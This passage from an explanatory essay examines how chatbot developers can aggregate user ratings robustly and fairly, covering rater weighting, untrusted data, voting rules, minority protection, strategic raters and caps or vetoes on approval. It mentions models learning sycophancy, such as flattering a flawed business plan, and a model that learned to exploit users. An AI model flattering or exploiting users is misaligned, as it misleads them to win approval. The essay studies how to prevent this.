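The formula also handles short records badly. Someone who has been right on their only checked rating has an observed accuracy of 100% and so gets infinite weight. A simple fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to everybody's record. That person's estimated accuracy then becomes two thirds and their weight 0.69, while someone who was right on nine of ten ratings gets a weight of 1.61. Most chatbot users rate so few responses that a developer may do better to estimate accuracy for each kind of rating, such as complaints about broken code, than for each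 user.

### When only one person sees each reply

Dawid and Skene's method needs several people to judge the same item. On a live chatbot, usually only the user who asked sees the reply. *Good Learners for Evil Teachers* (Dekel and Shamir, 2009) considers this problem in search engines, where the system learns which results are useful from each user's clicks, and some people click to promote their own pages.

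Their method limits how much influence any one teacher can have. It uses a support vector machine, a kind of classifier that gives each training example a number $\alpha_i$ measuring how strongly the example affects the result. Examples that contradict the emerging pattern tend to have high numbers, so a malicious teacher's average will usually be high. The method therefore requires, for each teacher $t$ with a set of examples $S_t$,

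$$\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t}\alpha_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i + \frac{\epsilon}{m\sqrt{|S_t|}},$$

where $m$ is the total number of examples. A teacher's average influence can't exceed the overall average by more than a small allowance, set by $\epsilon$. The allowance is larger for teachers with few examples, since their averages vary more by chance. With 1,000 examples, 40 teachers and a quarter of them malicious, Dekel and Shamir calculate a better than 93% chance that the limit won't affect any honest teacher.

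That guarantee assumes that most of the data is honest and that the developer assigns examples at random. Chatbot users choose their own questions, so the limit, like user-level filtering, could count against a pharmacist who disagrees with popular answers about medicines.

### Using a few trusted judgements

A developer may also suspect that most of the feedback on some subject is unreliable. If half the ratings are honest and the other half come from a campaign that imitates honest users except in how it rates, the data alone can't show which half to believe. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, proved that in many such cases a learner can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This works because bad data that resembles the good data can shift an answer only slightly, while bad data that would shift it a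 lot forms a separate cluster.

A small trusted set can then pick the right one. Suppose the ratings support three different reward models, and experts carefully check 50 comparisons. If one model agrees with the experts 90% of the time and the other two do no better than chance, the first will match the experts on about 45 comparisons and the others on about 25 each. A difference that large is very unlikely to be hidden by luck. Distinguishing a 90% model from an 85% one would take a few hundred checks. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of trusted examples needed to grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the list adds only a few checks.

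The trusted examples have to come from the same population as the honest data. Fifty checked answers about chemistry wouldn't show which model gives the best advice about a divorce. The proofs are also for convex problems, in which a learner can't get stuck in a poor solution, and training a large language model isn't convex. Still, when Meta trained BlenderBot 3x, a reward model learned more from fewer than 2,000 crowdworker labels than from 80,000 clicks. This suggests that a developer with a small budget should spend it on careful checks of a random sample.

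Trusted examples would also have to cover whatever an attacker targets, which is unlikely if the false claim concerns something obscure.

### When honest people disagree

All of these methods assume that each question has a right answer. That's reasonable for factual questions, such as the boiling point of water. But when people want different things from a chatbot, treating the minority's ratings as errors ignores what they want. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators could reverse the majority's decision about what was harmful, so the problem isn't limited to matters of taste.

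A developer who trains a single reward model on everybody's choices is running a kind of election. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, given unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the standard training method ranks replies by their Borda score, named after an 18th-century voting theorist. A reply's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

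Suppose someone asks how to get through their father's funeral, and the model can offer religious comfort, practical advice or a secular reflection on death. Religious users, who give 60% of the ratings, prefer them in that order. The other users, who give 40%, like the practical reply best, then the secular one, then the religious one.

| Reply | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
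| Religious | 60% | 2 |
| Practical | 70% | 1 |
| Secular | 20% | 0 |

The practical reply has the highest Borda score because everyone ranks it first or second. But many developers treat the minority's votes on each pair as noise and replace all the votes with the majority's verdict before training. The winner is then the reply that wins the most majority contests, so the model learns to give the religious reply, although 40% of users like it least.

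Borda scores favour replies that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, which critics say makes the results bland. The scores also depend on which alternatives the model writes. Without the secular reply, the religious one beats the practical one by 60% to 40%. Adding the secular reply, which nobody ranks first, makes the practical one win. Halpern and colleagues think this is a particular problem for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer. Ten paraphrases of the secular reply would raise the practical reply's score to about 95%, even if people's preferences stayed the same.

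### Three ways to protect minorities

One remedy is to train a separate reward model for each group, then choose how to combine them. Suppose religious users now give 80% of the ratings. The religious reply pleases 90% of them but only 10% of the others, and the practical reply pleases 65% of each group. The religious reply has the higher average, 74% to 65%. But the practical reply wins under a max-min rule, which maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off group, because it pleases at least 65% of each group and the religious reply pleases only 10% of one.

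This protects minorities whom the developer has identified, but identifying them may mean recording or guessing people's religion or politics. Small groups also supply few ratings, so their real preferences are hard to distinguish from careless ratings. And a max-min rule can give too much power to a group that dislikes everything, since that group will always be the worst off.

With separate models, the chatbot could also give each group the answer that group prefers. That would suit the funeral question, where strangers don't need to agree, but it would be a poor way to answer a question about vaccine safety. Williams and colleagues also found that a model which adapts to each user can learn to exploit some of them.

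Another remedy is to reward replies that please people who usually disagree. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, does this in Community Notes, where volunteers write and rate corrections to misleading posts. In a simplified form, its published algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $i_u$ is how generously the user rates. The product $f_u f_n$ measures how well the note matches the user's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings, so nobody has to declare their politics. The remaining term, $i_n$, measures the note's appeal apart from viewpoint, and it must be high for the note to appear publicly.

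If the two groups rating the funeral replies have viewpoints $+1$ and $-1$, this describes the religious reply's approval as 50% plus or minus 40 points, depending on the group, and the practical reply's as 65% in both groups. The practical reply therefore scores higher, 65% to 50%, even though religious users supply most of the ratings.

This approach needs many ratings of the same item from people with long rating histories, which private chats don't provide. A developer could show a fixed set of prompts to a panel, apply the approach to the panel's ratings, and train a reward model on the results. The approach also doesn't help a minority whose concerns cut across the main division. More importantly for sycophancy, people on both sides enjoy praise, so a reply that tells every user their business plan is brilliant could get high ratings from both left and right.

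The third approach is to treat the choice of rule as a decision in its own right. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups make joint decisions, to decide who gives input, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it. The theory can't determine which rule is best, because different rules protect different things. But before training begins, developers can use it to work out how each rule will affect a minority. If they choose a rule openly, others can ask them to defend it.

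### Raters who vote strategically

Any rule for combining people's preferences gives some of them a reason to misreport theirs. In the first version of the funeral example, the religious users don't get their favourite reply under the Borda rule. If they all pretend to like the practical reply least, its score falls from 70% to 40%, while the religious reply stays at 60% and wins. These are sincere users, not trolls in the usual sense, but they have worked out how to make their opinion count for more.

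Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a better rule can't remove this problem completely. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a voting rule that never rewards lying must either always follow one fixed voter's wishes or always choose between the same two options, even if voters prefer others. That is why guaranteeing honesty leads to such a large loss in their results. They also show that an existing method based on the max-min rule can reward misreporting.

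Their median method avoids the theorem because it leaves a small incentive to lie and covers only certain kinds of problem. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples each person rates, so quadrupling the examples halves it. This is another reason the method suits a paid panel better than the public.

A single user has little reason to rate answers strategically, because one click among millions changes almost nothing. Organised groups have more reason. People who wanted GPT-4o back, for example, could have given every GPT-5 answer a thumbs-down regardless of its quality. A developer could look for sudden changes in how a group rates ordinary answers, but would have to distinguish a campaign from many people disliking the same update.

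### Combining approval with other evidence

Even honest and representative ratings measure only what users approve of, so a developer needs a rule for combining them with other signals, such as expert judgements and checks against written standards. Four possible rules treat a flattering answer quite differently.

For the business plan that leaves out the rent, suppose the other signals together give the honest reply a score of 0.7 and the flattering one 0.6, while the predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 0.4 for the honest reply and 0.8 for the flattering one.

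| Rule | What happens to the flattering reply |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Wins if approval has more than 20% of the weight |
| Sum with approval capped at 0.5 | Wins if approval has more than 50% of the weight |
| Veto by experts or written standards | Loses at any weight, if the check notices the missing rent |
| Thumbs used only to find faults | Loses, because its popularity earns nothing |

A weighted sum uses all the information in the ratings, but a large enough advantage in approval can make up for almost any fault. A cap limits that advantage by ignoring any approval above 0.5, so a reply that delights users scores no higher than one they find acceptable, if the other signals are equal. Replies that people dislike, such as rude ones, still lose points. The cap fails if flattery doesn't lower the other scores at all. If both replies scored 0.7 on the other signals, the flattering one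 would win under a plain sum or a capped one, however little weight approval had. Lowering the cap to 0.4 would produce a tie, but it would also discard more of the information in users' ratings.

A veto protects best against faults that reviewers can recognise, but it doesn't remove the pressure towards flattery among the replies it allows. The judge in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment has the same weakness. A veto therefore works better with a cap, which reduces the reward for being the most flattering reply that passes.

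The last rule removes thumbs ratings from the reward. Reviewers investigate a thumbs-down and correct the model only if they find a fault. If the user marks down the honest reply for mentioning the rent, a reviewer can see that the reply was right. Nobody investigates the flattering reply, because the user was happy with it, so this rule won't uncover sycophancy the model has already learned from other signals. The reviews also take staff time, and the developer learns less about what users enjoy.

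The evidence on these rules is mostly indirect. Han and colleagues propose counting hearts only on helpful replies, which is a kind of veto, but the proposal is untested. For most chatbots, the safest combination is probably a veto on serious faults, a low cap on how much approval counts, and human review of a sample of both complaints and praise. Reviewing praise matters because happy users don't report flattery.

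The same choice arises when a company decides whether to release a model. After the April update, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavioural faults, which gives its testers something like a veto. A veto at release has an advantage over one inside training, because the model doesn't learn from the testers' verdicts and so can't adapt to what they miss. The advantage weakens if a company keeps making new versions until one passes.

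### Who should have the last word?

One argument for giving users the final say is that they know what they're trying to do. For example, a reviewer who has never met the widow may wrongly judge a condolence letter too sentimental. Another is that adults are entitled to make choices that experts consider unwise, and a chatbot that keeps correcting them can be disrespectful and tiresome.

Developers also have biases. Their staff write the standards, choose the experts and decide how to settle conflicts between principles. They may prefer a cautious refusal because it protects the company, even when the user needs an answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution for an AI system also comes from combining people's preferences about principles. Replacing user ratings with written rules therefore moves the disagreement to a smaller group of people, whom users usually can't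 vote out.

The case for limiting the influence of user feedback is that users can't judge what they can't see, and that a chatbot's advice also affects other people. If someone misses their sister's wedding on a chatbot's advice, the sister never gets to rate that advice. OpenAI concluded after the April update that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", which is hard to dispute because the company chooses how to train the model.

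Much of this conflict disappears if different people have authority over different questions. Users should decide how long an answer is, how warm it sounds and what it's meant to achieve. Reliable sources should settle factual questions, even when most raters prefer the wrong answer. Limits on encouraging violence or self-harm should come from standards the developer publishes, so that outsiders can criticise them. Complaints about needless refusals should be one reason to revise those standards.

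It also matters whether feedback changes one person's chatbot or everyone's. Someone who wants a gentler tone can choose it in the settings without affecting anybody else. But when a developer trains on that person's thumbs-up, the advice strangers get about their own families and money also changes. Respect for a user's choices is a good reason to honour the setting, but a much weaker reason to let their rating shape a model that other people rely on.
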